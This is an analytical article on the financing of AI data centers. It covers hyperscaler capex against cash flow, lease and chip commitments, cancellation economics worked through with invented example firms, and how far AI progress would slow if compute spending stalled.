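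Savings would reduce the cuts for a while. Alphabet's $265.1 billion in cash and securities would cover a deficit of $21 billion to $31 billion a quarter for two to three years. S&P expects Meta's free cash flow to be minus $71 billion in 2027, according to Globes. The $82.45 billion in cash and securities that Meta had at the end of September would cover a deficit of that size for a little over a year.

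The laboratories' difficulties could also reduce the hyperscalers' cash flow. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the latest quarter, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026). If OpenAI stopped paying and nobody else rented the machines, Microsoft's free cash flow would fall from $18.6 billion to about $8.6 billion, ignoring taxes and any savings on power, which is less than it paid its shareholders. Microsoft would lose about as much if it gave OpenAI the same computing power for free.

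So Microsoft could just about cover what OpenAI owes it by spending a little less on buybacks. It would have to borrow or cut something else to also pay what OpenAI owes Oracle and others. Microsoft might well find other customers for the machines, since demand for computing power still exceeded supply in October, but that would be harder if a crunch hit many AI companies at once.

These payments are still fairly small for the five companies as a group. Anthropic's entire computing bill averaged about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, and some of that went to neoclouds and other suppliers. Even counting all of it, Anthropic's bill and OpenAI's $10 billion add up to only about 7% of the five companies' operating cash flow. The total has probably grown since, and it excludes OpenAI's payments to companies other than Microsoft.

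The hyperscalers are also each other's customers. Amazon (2026) lists Meta among the companies that signed new agreements with its cloud business. If Meta had to save money, it might rent less computing capacity from Amazon.

A cut in capex wouldn't necessarily reduce training by the same amount. Meta says its existing and scheduled capacity lets it move resources between model training, its core business and new products. But companies can't drop every project immediately. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, and some of that spending would continue whether or not it was related to training.

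### Epoch AI's two growth rates

The research organization Epoch AI (2026) estimated that hyperscalers' capex would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if recent trends continued. It fitted a constant growth rate to each series, using the same five companies' quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%.

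Capex as a share of operating cash flow therefore grows by a factor of 1.70 / 1.23, or about 1.38, every year. If a company starts with capex at a fraction r of its operating cash flow, the time until the two are equal is

years to crossover = ln(1 / r) / ln(1.38)

A company that spends half of its operating cash flow on capex would reach that point in a little over two years, and one that spends 90% in about four months.

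The five companies' combined free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, as projected, but the projections for individual companies were less accurate. Epoch AI projected that Alphabet's would turn negative around the first quarter of 2027, Meta's around the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft's around the third quarter of 2028. Alphabet's was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than projected.

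The group's crossover date also depends on the method. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier or later can put it anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for seasons delays it by about a quarter. Stock analysts' forecasts were less accurate. In January they expected the five to spend about $485 billion in 2026, but by July they expected about $730 billion, according to Khaleej Times.

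Crossing means only that the companies can't keep increasing capex at this rate without savings, loans or new shares. They aren't necessarily losing money or about to run out of it. Like Millbrook, all five were still profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis.

The five companies also depend more on outside money the longer their capex grows faster than their cash flow. If the latest quarter's figures grew at Epoch AI's rates for another year, the companies would spend $392 billion a quarter and take in $244 billion. Losing outside money would then force them to cut capex by 38%, compared with 14% now, even if they pooled their cash. But $244 billion is still more than they spend now, so a crunch in late 2027 could push capex far below the companies' plans and still leave it at about the 2026 level.

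The 70% trend may be too steep to last that long. Spending $392 billion a quarter would come to nearly $1.6 trillion a year, but *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that several banks expect AI-related capex of about $1 trillion in 2027. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites a technology analyst who expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, a third of it beyond what their businesses bring in. That total looks low, since their plans for 2026 alone add up to as much as $740 billion.

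Epoch AI also doesn't model how much cash the new data centers will earn, which is probably the biggest gap in the projection. The five companies' operating cash flow rose by 29% in the first nine months of 2026, faster than the 23% trend. Google's cloud business roughly tripled its operating income in a year, to $11.1 billion in the latest quarter. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but this assumes that customers who may themselves depend on investors will keep buying.

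Amazon has recovered from a shortfall before. Its free cash flow was minus $23.5 billion in the twelve months to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK, and had risen to $14.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2025. The latest shortfall is nearly twice as large as the one in 2022.

### How the companies fill the gap

Alphabet raised money well before it needed it. On 1 June 2026 it priced a share sale of $84.75 billion, alongside a $10 billion purchase by the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* gives a total of $85 billion, so accounts differ on whether Berkshire's money is included. Alphabet's shares fell by 6% over the next month. From July to September it raised another $41.1 billion from bonds and shares, more than four times its deficit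 for that quarter.

Meta announced its plan in October, while the squeeze was under way. Globes puts it at up to $97.5 billion, slightly more than the figure Hindustan Times gave. It consists of:

- $25 billion of ordinary shares
- $12.5 billion of preferred shares, which pay 6.5% a year and later convert into ordinary ones
- up to $60 billion of shares that Meta can sell later

Nvidia said it would buy $3 billion of the shares and AMD said it would buy $1 billion, so some of Meta's outside money would come from companies that sell it chips. If Meta sold everything on offer, it could cover the deficit S&P expects in 2027 and have about $26 billion left over.

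On 30 October S&P kept Meta's credit rating at AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative, which means it may lower the rating. It expects Meta to borrow to cover its entire 2028 deficit, and it isn't sure when Meta's AI investments will earn more than they cost. Meta disputes the assessment. Lenders were still willing to fund Meta in the first week of November, when it sold €9 billion of bonds, but S&P's forecast depends on them remaining willing for at least two more years.

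Microsoft borrowed $25 billion in late October even though it had a surplus, and investors placed orders for about $115 billion, according to Globes. On bonds due in 2066, it paid 1.05 percentage points more than the US government, while Alphabet's 40-year bonds were trading at a premium of about 1.33 points. That 0.28-point difference would come to $28 million a year on a $10 billion loan, which is too little to decide whether Alphabet builds a data center.

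Oracle has promised to borrow less. In its fiscal year to May 2026 it raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from shares, IT-Online reports. On 28 October it said it would raise no more than $20 billion of further financing for AI through fiscal 2030, and that its capex would peak in the current fiscal year and the next, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. At the latest quarter's rate, Oracle's deficit would use up $20 billion in less than a year. Its $10 billion bond sale in early November may already count towards the limit. Unless its customers' payments rise quickly, Oracle will have to build less or exceed the limit.

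We can't tell from these deals what would happen if investors refused to fund the large companies as well as the weaker ones. Alphabet and Microsoft would be in the best position because they have raised far more than they immediately needed.

### Would managers keep spending?

In October 2026 most of the companies still planned to keep spending heavily. Alphabet's Ashkenazi said capex would rise significantly in 2027 from the $195 billion to $205 billion planned for 2026, but gave no figure. Meta hadn't finished its 2027 budget but expected to "continue investing aggressively". Amazon kept its $220 billion plan for 2026 even as its shares fell 7% after its results. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The companies gave this guidance before the worst of the squeeze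 in November, and they can revise it every quarter.

Microsoft may choose to spend less than it can afford. It forecast capex of $50 billion for the last quarter of 2026 and positive cash flow for its fiscal year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. If Microsoft is determined to keep cash flow positive, it will cut capex when revenue disappoints, even though it can borrow more cheaply than its competitors. Microsoft would then be one of the companies least likely to replace other funders, despite being the most able to.

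Shareholders have less power over Meta, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. Meta plans to create non-voting Class C shares in January 2027 and give shareholders one for every share they own. That won't change anyone's voting power, but Meta can then sell more Class C shares to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. The board committee that recommended the new shares cited both the cost of competing in AI and keeping Zuckerberg in charge. Investors who dislike his plans can still refuse to buy the new shares or sell the ones they have.

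That control didn't prevent Meta from cutting back after its share price collapsed in 2022. That October, Meta forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, up from about $32 billion in 2022. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day and lost nearly two-thirds of their value over the year. In November Meta announced 11,000 layoffs. By February 2023 it had lowered its capex forecast to between $30 billion and $33 billion. It eventually spent about $28 billion, 12% less than in 2022 and 23% below the midpoint of its original forecast.

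Meta had positive free cash flow for 2022 and ended the year with about $40 billion in cash and securities. Investors can therefore make a company spend less without cutting off its funding or holding a majority of its votes. However, the share price wasn't the only possible cause of the lower forecast, which Meta attributed to a cheaper data-center design that it might have adopted anyway.

Zuckerberg also protected the project he cared about most. Losses at Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets, grew from about $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023 while the rest of the company was saving. AI now seems to have that protection. Meta employed 15% fewer people in September 2026 than a year earlier, and it expects Reality Labs' losses to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027 as it moves money to other priorities, "primarily AI".

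If its shares collapsed again, Meta would probably try to cut other spending before AI. But AI has become so expensive that those cuts may not be enough. Even closing Reality Labs and saving the entire $15 billion would cover only about a fifth of the deficit S&P expects in 2027.

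## Which data-center commitments can be cancelled

A company that runs short of money can drop a data center it has only announced, but it has to keep paying for one it has leased. Headline figures for AI spending often combine both with money already spent. Alphabet can't get back the $51.4 billion it spent on chips and buildings in the third quarter of 2026. It will also owe rent on the data centers it has agreed to lease, even if it no longer wants them. It can still revise part of the higher capex it has promised for 2027.

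A company with few binding contracts could cut a lot of its data-center spending in a capital crunch. But it might not want to, because a half-finished data center is often worth finishing even if the project would no longer be worth starting.

### When to finish a half-built site

Stopping halfway saves the rest of the construction bill. The company may also recover something, for example by reselling chips, though it may owe penalties to builders and suppliers. Leaving politics aside, it should finish the site if

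V > C + R − P

V is the present value of what the finished site should earn after running costs, and C is the cost to complete it. R is whatever else the company would recover or save by stopping, and P is the penalties it would owe.

Suppose a fictional company, Fernhill Compute, is building a one-gigawatt data center. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that such a site costs about $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Fernhill has done 60% of the work, spent $24.6 billion, and has $16.4 billion left to spend. If it stopped now, it would recover $6 billion and owe $2 billion in penalties. Finishing therefore makes financial sense only if the completed site would be worth more than $20.4 billion, which is the $16.4 billion still to be spent plus the $6 billion Fernhill would give up by continuing,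 minus the $2 billion in penalties it would avoid.

Fernhill expects to rent out its chips 80% of the time for five years and assumes the site is worthless after that. Power, staff and repairs cost $1.5 billion a year. Fernhill discounts future income at 10% a year.

| | Compute rents for $3 per chip-hour | Compute rents for $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $8.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
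| Yearly income after running costs | $7.3 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Present value over five years | $27.8 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Value needed to justify finishing | $20.4 billion | $20.4 billion |
| Decision | Finish | Stop |

The decision flips at about $2.34 an hour.

The calculation excludes the $24.6 billion that Fernhill has already spent. At $2 an hour, finishing the site would leave Fernhill $3.8 billion worse off than stopping, and a manager who insists on finishing because of the money already spent is committing the sunk-cost fallacy. At $3 an hour, finishing would leave Fernhill $7.4 billion better off than stopping, so it would be a mistake to abandon the site because it will never earn back its full $41 billion.

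Past spending matters indirectly because it reduces the amount left to pay. If Fernhill had built only 10% of the site, it would still have to spend $36.9 billion, and stopping would be right at either price. A crunch should therefore hit early-stage projects much harder than nearly finished ones.

Cancellation penalties also give companies a reason to finish projects. If Fernhill had ordered its chips under a strict contract and owed $8 billion for stopping, the site would need to be worth only $14.4 billion to justify finishing it, and it would be worth that much even at $2 an hour.

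If compute rents for $3, the site is still worth finishing even with borrowing at 18%, about what buyers of CoreWeave's bonds demanded in late November. At that discount rate, it is worth $22.9 billion. The bigger danger is that Fernhill can't borrow $16.4 billion at any interest rate. It could then sell the site to a buyer who has the money, and the buyer would face the same calculation with the purchase price added.

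### How the tenant's credit pays for the building

Fernhill would have an easier decision if a reliable tenant had signed a long lease, because its income would no longer depend on the market price of compute. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, lenders are willing to finance a data center because a company with an investment-grade credit rating has promised to pay rent on it for years.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily play that role because they "generally lack comparable standalone credit profiles", as Van Nieuwerburgh writes in a passage quoted by Ghosh in the Indian newspaper Mint. They usually get their computing power through hyperscalers instead, "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness", as Van Nieuwerburgh puts it in a March 2026 draft. If Anthropic stopped paying Microsoft, Microsoft would still owe rent to its landlords, and the landlords would still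 owe their lenders.

This lets developers borrow heavily. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft says debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power supply, even when the tenant has little debt. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a paper on the University of Chicago's business school site, describes long contracts as "quasi-credit". The contracts raise a company's value, which lets it borrow and build more. If investors begin to doubt the contracts, the process reverses, and companies can borrow less just when they need the money.

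Signed leases have grown quickly. In February 2026, Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $969 billion of lease commitments at the five hyperscalers. Fortune (2026) reports that Moody's put the total at $1.2 trillion in July, including more than $820 billion for data centers still under construction. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because by July Moody's was tracking six companies, including CoreWeave, according to an article reposted by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva.

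The Star's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) arrives at an even larger figure for leases that haven't started, about $1.16 trillion for the five hyperscalers alone. It includes $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July, and Moody's may have worked from older filings. By company, the figures are:

- Microsoft, $329.1 billion
- Meta, about $347 billion with the July leases
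- Oracle, $260 billion
- Amazon, $137.2 billion
- Alphabet, $85.2 billion

These sums cover many years of rent. Spread evenly over fifteen years, $1.16 trillion is about $77 billion a year, or a tenth of the five companies' operating cash flow at the latest quarter's rate. Oracle is much more exposed than the others because its share would be about $17 billion a year, more than half of the $32 billion its operations brought in during its last fiscal year.

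If the leases were shorter, the yearly burden would be heavier but end sooner. GlobeSt (2026) reports that many data-center leases now run for five years instead of the traditional ten to fifteen. The landlord then has to find a new tenant, or persuade the old one to stay, long before the building wears out. A five-year lease commits a tenant to pay for a site through a short crunch, but what happens to the site in the 2030s remains largely uncertain.

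A tenant usually owes nothing until the landlord delivers a usable building. Moody's *Power without delivery* warns that a completed data center may still lack electricity and earn nothing. Depending on the contract, a long delay may let the tenant leave or demand better terms, so a tenant that wants to save money has a reason to insist on the deadline.

Investors may be slow to notice trouble because companies don't have to put a lease on their balance sheets until it starts. David Gonzales, an accounting specialist at Moody's, told Bisnow that companies can put off reporting the liability "until the last minute", so the reported liability may be a late indicator of whether a project, or AI in general, is healthy.

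### Cloud contracts and chip orders

Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft total at least $269 billion. These contracts protect the suppliers well if Anthropic no longer wants the capacity, but much less if it runs out of cash, because the suppliers would then have to compete with its other creditors for payment.

If a laboratory fails, the cloud company that rented chips to it still has the machines. If the laboratory had promised $3 an hour for each chip and other customers will pay $2, the cloud company loses a third of its expected revenue. If there are no other customers, it loses all of that revenue. In both cases it still has to pay for the chips and the building. The loss is therefore smallest when one laboratory fails for reasons specific to it, and largest when demand for AI falls everywhere.

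Hyperscalers also owe money for equipment that suppliers haven't delivered yet. Morgan Stanley counted $1.7 trillion of commitments to buy chips, memory, networking gear and similar goods, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The total covers the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom as well as the five hyperscalers, so it probably counts some demand twice. When Google orders chips, the chipmaker has to order parts from its own suppliers. Google had committed $707 billion, almost ten times its figure for 2025.

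If a laboratory can't pay, the company that ordered the chips still owes the chipmaker. But chips are easier to redirect than buildings, and a chipmaker with a waiting list may let a customer delay. In a general slump, it would have no waiting list and would have more reason to hold customers to their orders. The $1.7 trillion total doesn't separate orders that a buyer can cancel for a small fee from those it must pay for in full.

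### Meta's way out of Hyperion

Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft describes a more unusual contract for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion through special-purpose vehicles in October 2025. Beignet is to build about two gigawatts of capacity for around $30 billion. The chips alone would cost about $56 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, so the loan seems to cover mainly buildings and power.

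Lenders wanted rent for twenty years, but Meta didn't want to commit for that long, so it signed five leases of four years each, running from 2029 to 2049. Each time a lease ends, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. The venture then sells whatever Meta gives up, and Meta pays the difference if the sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, a promise called a *residual value guarantee*.

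Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $20 billion and Meta leaves. If demand is strong and the campus sells for $22 billion, Meta owes nothing. If compute has become cheap and the campus sells for $8 billion, Meta owes the $12 billion difference. Leaving therefore costs Meta the most when no other company wants the site, which is also when Meta would be most likely to want to leave.

No independent laboratory backs Hyperion, so Meta pays in either case. If Meta couldn't pay, the owners would take the first losses. But debt equals about 90% of the project's value, so the lenders would lose money once the site lost more than about a tenth of its value.

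Meta paid for this flexibility. Beignet's bonds yield 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid to borrow directly. Over the life of the bonds, the difference comes to more than $5 billion, which Meta pays through its rent. In return, neither the future leases nor the guarantee appears on its balance sheet for now, although Meta will have to honor one or the other. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls this kind of arrangement "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*.

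Meta isn't alone. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data-center spending off their balance sheets in under two years. Such structures mainly make it harder to see who would pay if a project were cancelled, and don't make cancelling it much easier.

### Guarantees from suppliers

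A laboratory or neocloud with weak credit can sometimes rely on a supplier's credit to borrow. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. If a laboratory stopped renting from CoreWeave, Nvidia would have to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave couldn't resell, within the terms of that order. The order is small compared with CoreWeave's $104 billion of contracted revenue.

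Then, in the summer of 2026, six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, said they were working together on a much larger plan to lend $500 billion to Nvidia's customers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026). IEEE ComSoc sees the plan as a sign that AI companies can't, or won't, pay for their spending in the usual way. The $500 billion shouldn't be counted as an Nvidia guarantee, because the six firms and their investors would bear any losses unless Nvidia agreed to cover them.

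Nvidia's guarantees are least reliable when its customers most need them, because if AI companies stop buying chips, Nvidia has to pay out on them while its own sales are falling. Broadcom has the same problem with the $29 billion of debt it guarantees for Anthropic's chips.

Google has more varied income and could benefit if a laboratory fails. It has backed Anthropic's leases at TeraWulf's Kentucky campus, and Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, argues that such backing can also give the backer rights to the capacity. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google might have to cover the leases but also gain a useful data center, which would keep running under the control of an Anthropic competitor.

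### What circular deals add

Some suppliers also invest in their customers, as Google and Amazon do in Anthropic. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such circular deals in its October 2026 report on financial stability. These deals have involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt since 2023, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, according to the summary in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026).

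The three figures shouldn't be added together, because the debt may help pay for the purchases. The companies receiving the investments promised to spend nearly five dollars for every dollar of equity, so investors aren't simply getting their own money back. Most of the money has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, and a crunch would cut off funding from lenders and new investors.

If one of these companies got into trouble, its investors would lose both a stake and a customer, and the IMF worries that the debt would also become less safe. The companies that received the investments owe about $320 billion of the debt, including loans that investors guarantee, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*.

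In a November working paper, Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modeled how missed payments would spread. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* reports that private losses in their bad scenario were about 30% smaller when they stopped missed payments from spreading between key companies. So in this model, most of the losses came from the scenario's weak economy. The model gives no probability for the scenario. The work still matters to lenders with money in many data centers, since the same few tenants may be paying for all of them.

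In April 2026, the IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would have only a "modest" effect on financial stability. In its October report, the IMF still doesn't predict a crisis, but it now considers a fall in AI-related prices one of the main risks to markets.

### What companies have already cancelled

Microsoft is the clearest early example of a company cancelling data-center plans. In February 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later it reported that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe. In April Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio. Microsoft hadn't yet fully committed to many of these projects. TD Cowen also said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity.

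Microsoft's pullback was temporary. By August 2026 it had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, so its earlier cancellations are weak evidence of its long-term demand for computing power.

In December 2025 Blue Owl declined to finance a $10 billion data center in Michigan that Oracle planned to supply to OpenAI. Oracle said that the developer had chosen another investor and that the project was on schedule. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their flagship site in Abilene, Texas, after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta was considering taking the space. Both projects attracted interest from others after these withdrawals, which would be less likely in a general capital crunch.

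Nvidia also put less into OpenAI than it had announced. In September 2025, the two companies signed a letter of intent, which is usually not binding, for an investment of up to $100 billion. Nvidia put in $30 billion, and in March 2026 Jensen Huang said the full $100 billion was "not in the cards", according to the essay *The economics of the AI boom*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, CNBC reported, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute through 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the commitments may not have fallen by more than half. The $1.4 trillion was probably never a single binding debt, because large AI deals often depend on financing, on completed buildings or on later decisions to expand. OpenAI can let the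 parts of a deal that depend on such conditions lapse without breaking a contract.

Even the firmest contracts with OpenAI depend on its ability to pay. Its agreement with Oracle is worth a reported $300 billion over about five years, or $60 billion a year on average. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026. It could afford Oracle's bill if revenue reaches the $105 billion it has forecast for 2027, though it has other suppliers to pay. If revenue falls well short and investors won't cover the difference, Oracle could try to enforce the contract, but it would probably be better off accepting lower or later payments than pushing its largest customer into bankruptcy.

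These cases mostly involve early plans, expansions and promised investments, the commitments one would expect companies to drop first under the rule for half-built sites. None shows a company abandoning a nearly finished data center because it ran out of money.

### Paying for capacity without training on it

Even a contract that can't be cancelled only requires a company to pay for computing capacity, not to train a frontier model on it.

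Alder Labs, the invented laboratory from earlier, spends $100 million a year on compute and earns $50 million from customers. It uses half of its chips for training and half to serve those customers. If investors stopped funding it and it couldn't reduce its compute bill, it could stop training and rent the extra capacity to new customers. If the new customers paid as much as the existing ones, Alder would earn $100 million and cover its bill. The data centers would stay open and their lenders would still receive interest, but Alder would have no new model.

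That works only if enough customers want the capacity. Otherwise, half of Alder's chips would sit idle, and training another model on them would cost little beyond the researchers' pay, since Alder owes the rent anyway. A binding contract could therefore lead a laboratory to train less when demand is strong and more when demand is weak, provided it can stay in business. This doesn't settle how capable a model it could train on the chips it already has.

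A hyperscaler has even more choice in how it uses its computing capacity. Microsoft could honor every lease it has signed and use the data centers to run office software and other companies' models, and Meta could use its chips to select which advertisements people see.

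## How much slower AI progress would be with less money

If spending on computing power stopped growing but didn't fall, AI would probably improve at a fifth to half of its recent pace. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how well researchers could improve algorithms without more chips for their experiments. Progress would continue because the chips already in data centers would keep running and each new generation would do more for the same money.

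### Why finished data centers would stay open

A crash can bankrupt the owner of a data center, but the next owner still gains by running the chips as long as they rent for more than they cost to run. Shutting them down wouldn't recover the original purchase price.

Electricity is the biggest running cost. Analysts usually measure AI chips against the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. An Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 13 cents an hour per H100 equivalent.

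Renting an H100 costs far more than powering it. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the rent at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the neocloud Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for on-demand H100s from 1 October. Electricity is about 4% of a $3 hourly rent, and would be about 10% at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

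Owners also pay for staff and repairs. Fernhill Compute, the invented company with a half-built site, would have running costs of $1.5 billion a year, or about 51 cents for every chip-hour it rented out. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, Fernhill was right to abandon the site. But if it had already finished the site, it should keep it open even at $1, because the rent would still more than cover the running costs.

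Rents for chips, even old ones, rose for most of 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that the H100's rent was 54% higher in October than in January, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%. Both cite the data provider Ornn. The 54% may be relative to the rent expected for a steadily depreciating chip, not to the January rent.

Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks in November, according to an executive quoted in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. Hourly rents fell less, with Nvidia's B200 down 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

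New US export rules also pushed rents down, along with the funding squeeze. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rules left Asian data centers with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies, so they tried to sell it to Americans instead. Rent for the newer B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, but it had been $4.55 a year earlier. A further 40% drop from November's rent would still leave it above $4.

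Rents could fall much further if AI companies' customers spent less. According to the Greek site ot.gr, Axios reported that the price of AI output had dropped significantly by November, while H100 rents had risen over the year. Even so, a $3 rent would have to fall by more than 80% before Fernhill would save money by closing.

A slump would make computing power cheaper for any laboratory that still had money. Laboratories can cut training and experiments at short notice, but cloud companies need years of rent to recover what they paid for their machines, so the cloud companies and their lenders would take most of the loss.

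### What the existing chips could train

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI compiled its estimates, took about 5 × 10²⁶. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and in practice a large run might achieve 40% of that. On 100,000 H100s, a run the size of Grok 4's would therefore take

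5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

The rent would be about $1 billion at $3 an hour per chip, or about $350 million if the price fell to $1 an hour.

The world has far more than 100,000 of these chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 million to 16 million were running. Sales had reached about 12 million by mid-2025, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the total grew 2.6-fold over the next year, which would make it about 31 million by mid-2026. Installation takes a quarter or two, so most of those chips should be running by December. The 145-day run would use about 0.3% of them.

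A single training run needs its chips close together or very well connected, so the size of the largest data center matters more than the total number of chips worldwide. In November 2026, the largest known data center had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI (2026). In 145 days, it could complete a training run using 15 times as much computation as Grok 4's.

Laboratories have probably used up much of that room already, though they rarely disclose the size of their runs. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they were nearly ten times as large by December 2026. The biggest existing site would then allow only about three more months of growth at that pace, unless a laboratory trained for longer or connected several sites.

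Frontier laboratories could also take over chips that now do other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
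| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of what was running. If the world's stock of chips had stopped growing then and the five had taken over all the rest, their computing power would have grown 2- to 2.6-fold. At fivefold growth a year, they would have reached that limit in five to seven months.

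In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research and development. Half of its year-end total is about 870,000 H100s, so a 100,000-chip training run would use about an eighth of its research capacity. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research capacity went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab short of money could therefore protect one big run by cutting experiments, but that would hold back later models.

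### Surplus fiber and surplus chips

Optimists often compare AI data centers with the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies laid before their crash in 2001. Many of the investors lost their money, but the cables remained and later carried the internet's growing traffic.

The companies had expected traffic to double every 100 days, or to grow more than tenfold a year, but it was only doubling each year, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost at least 90% of their peak value. A network built for two years of tenfold growth starts with 100 times the capacity it needs, and takes between six and seven years to fill if traffic doubles each year.

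Fiber could sit unused that long and still be useful. Much of the expense was in digging and installing ducts, which last for decades, and companies can replace the fiber inside them fairly cheaply. The British railways of the 1840s lasted even longer. Odlyzko says hardly any lines went unused after investors lost their money, because revenue covered the running costs.

Companies have much less time to find customers for AI chips than for telecom ducts. Transformer reports that companies build AI data centers to last perhaps three to five years. Chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, new chips would offer more than seven times as much performance per dollar as a chip that had sat unused for five years. Only the building and the power connection stay useful for a long time, as a telecom duct does, and they account for about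 a third of the cost of a new AI site.

Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School also doubts that companies could use these data centers for much besides AI, because the chips suit few other tasks and the sites are often far from users. But distance may not matter much. One reader of the article commented that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT needed roughly half a second to start answering.

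Old chips have stayed useful longer than the three-to-five-year estimate suggests. Six-year-old A100s cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, but that was during a boom, when customers couldn't get enough new chips. If companies kept buying better chips during a slump in demand, the oldest would become unprofitable first, because they use more electricity for the same work. If nobody could afford new chips, the old ones would stay in use longer.

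A short crash would leave the surviving AI labs with cheap, useful machines, but after five years without investment, they would be left mostly with buildings and power connections.

### More computing power for the same money

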